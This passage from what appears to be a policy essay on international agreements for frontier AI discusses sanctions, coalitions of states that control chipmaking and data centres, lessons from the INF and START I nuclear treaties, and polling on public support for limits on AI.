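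The size of the penalty is another problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but find few concrete proposals for enforcement. If a state believed that AGI would let it dominate the world, it might accept years of sanctions to build it. Governments also rarely impose severe sanctions for small breaches, but they would have to here, because the offender might already have won by the time it committed a large one.

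### Coalitions of states without frontier developers

Countries that do not build frontier models still control some of what developers need, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, and the large European market. If these governments acted together, they could limit access to equipment, sites or customers to developers that accepted outside testing.

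Such conditions would affect companies more directly than governments. An American developer might accept tests to keep its European customers even if the US government opposed a treaty. Chinese companies that rent computing power in Southeast Asia might accept them to keep that access. The coalition would have little influence over a military project that needed no foreign customers and already had its chips.

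Each member would also be tempted to let the others bear the cost. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, it would lose revenue at once, while every country would share the gain in safety. The great powers can also pressure members one at a time. ABC News reports that bills before the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If they complied, Dutch machines would become part of American strategy, and the coalition would lose much of its claim to be neutral.

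A coalition could also add another set of rules to those of Washington, Beijing and Brussels. It would be less likely to divide states if it adopted existing test methods and let any country join, including the United States and China.

### A treaty that held and one that failed

Two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are useful to compare because they had the same main parties and similar ways of checking compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules. Under both treaties, the two sides exchanged data, watched each other by satellite and let inspectors visit their bases. An agreement on frontier AI would probably also depend on two dominant states and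 on both inspections and intelligence.

START I lasted its full term, and inspections continued until it expired in 2009. The United States and Russia had met its limits by December 2001. The INF Treaty also began well, and the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Its ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden missile in 2008. It accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaching the treaty too.

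American intelligence officials described how Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed tests of sea-based missiles from fixed launchers on land, so Russia first tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, then over a short distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. An AI developer could similarly hide a violation by combining several permitted training runs, or by developing a dangerous skill under an exception for medical research.

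Outsiders also affected the two treaties differently. China had signed neither and was building many of the medium-range missiles that only the INF Treaty banned. Russian leaders complained that their neighbours could have such missiles when Russia could not, and the Trump administration also cited China when it withdrew from the INF Treaty. China had far fewer long-range weapons, so START I did not put either party at a similar disadvantage.

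Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also much worse in 2019 than in the 1990s, and START I was meant to last only 15 years. The comparison still suggests that inspections under an AI agreement should continue for as long as its limits apply, and that two states may abandon even a successful agreement if a third state outside it can catch up.

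### Public support

Voters in several countries are more cautious about AI than their governments. In a survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, the Pew Research Center found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The survey did not include China.

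Two other polls were more directly about limits on AI. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that also campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults. In that survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

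These answers show broad support for caution but not necessarily for an international agreement. The questions left out the choice governments say they face between restraint and losing to a rival. Some people who support a ban might change their minds if they expected China to ignore it. Campaign groups commissioned the two polls with the strongest results.

In the Pew survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This suggests that a coalition including the EU would have a modest advantage in public trust over an agreement run by the two countries that build frontier models.

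Public support alone would not bring the United States into a treaty. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members could block one that most Americans wanted. A president can make less formal agreements alone, as Trump has done with the US-China warning channel, but the next president can drop them just as easily. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so outsiders have less evidence for judging how much public opinion would pressure Beijing to keep an agreement.
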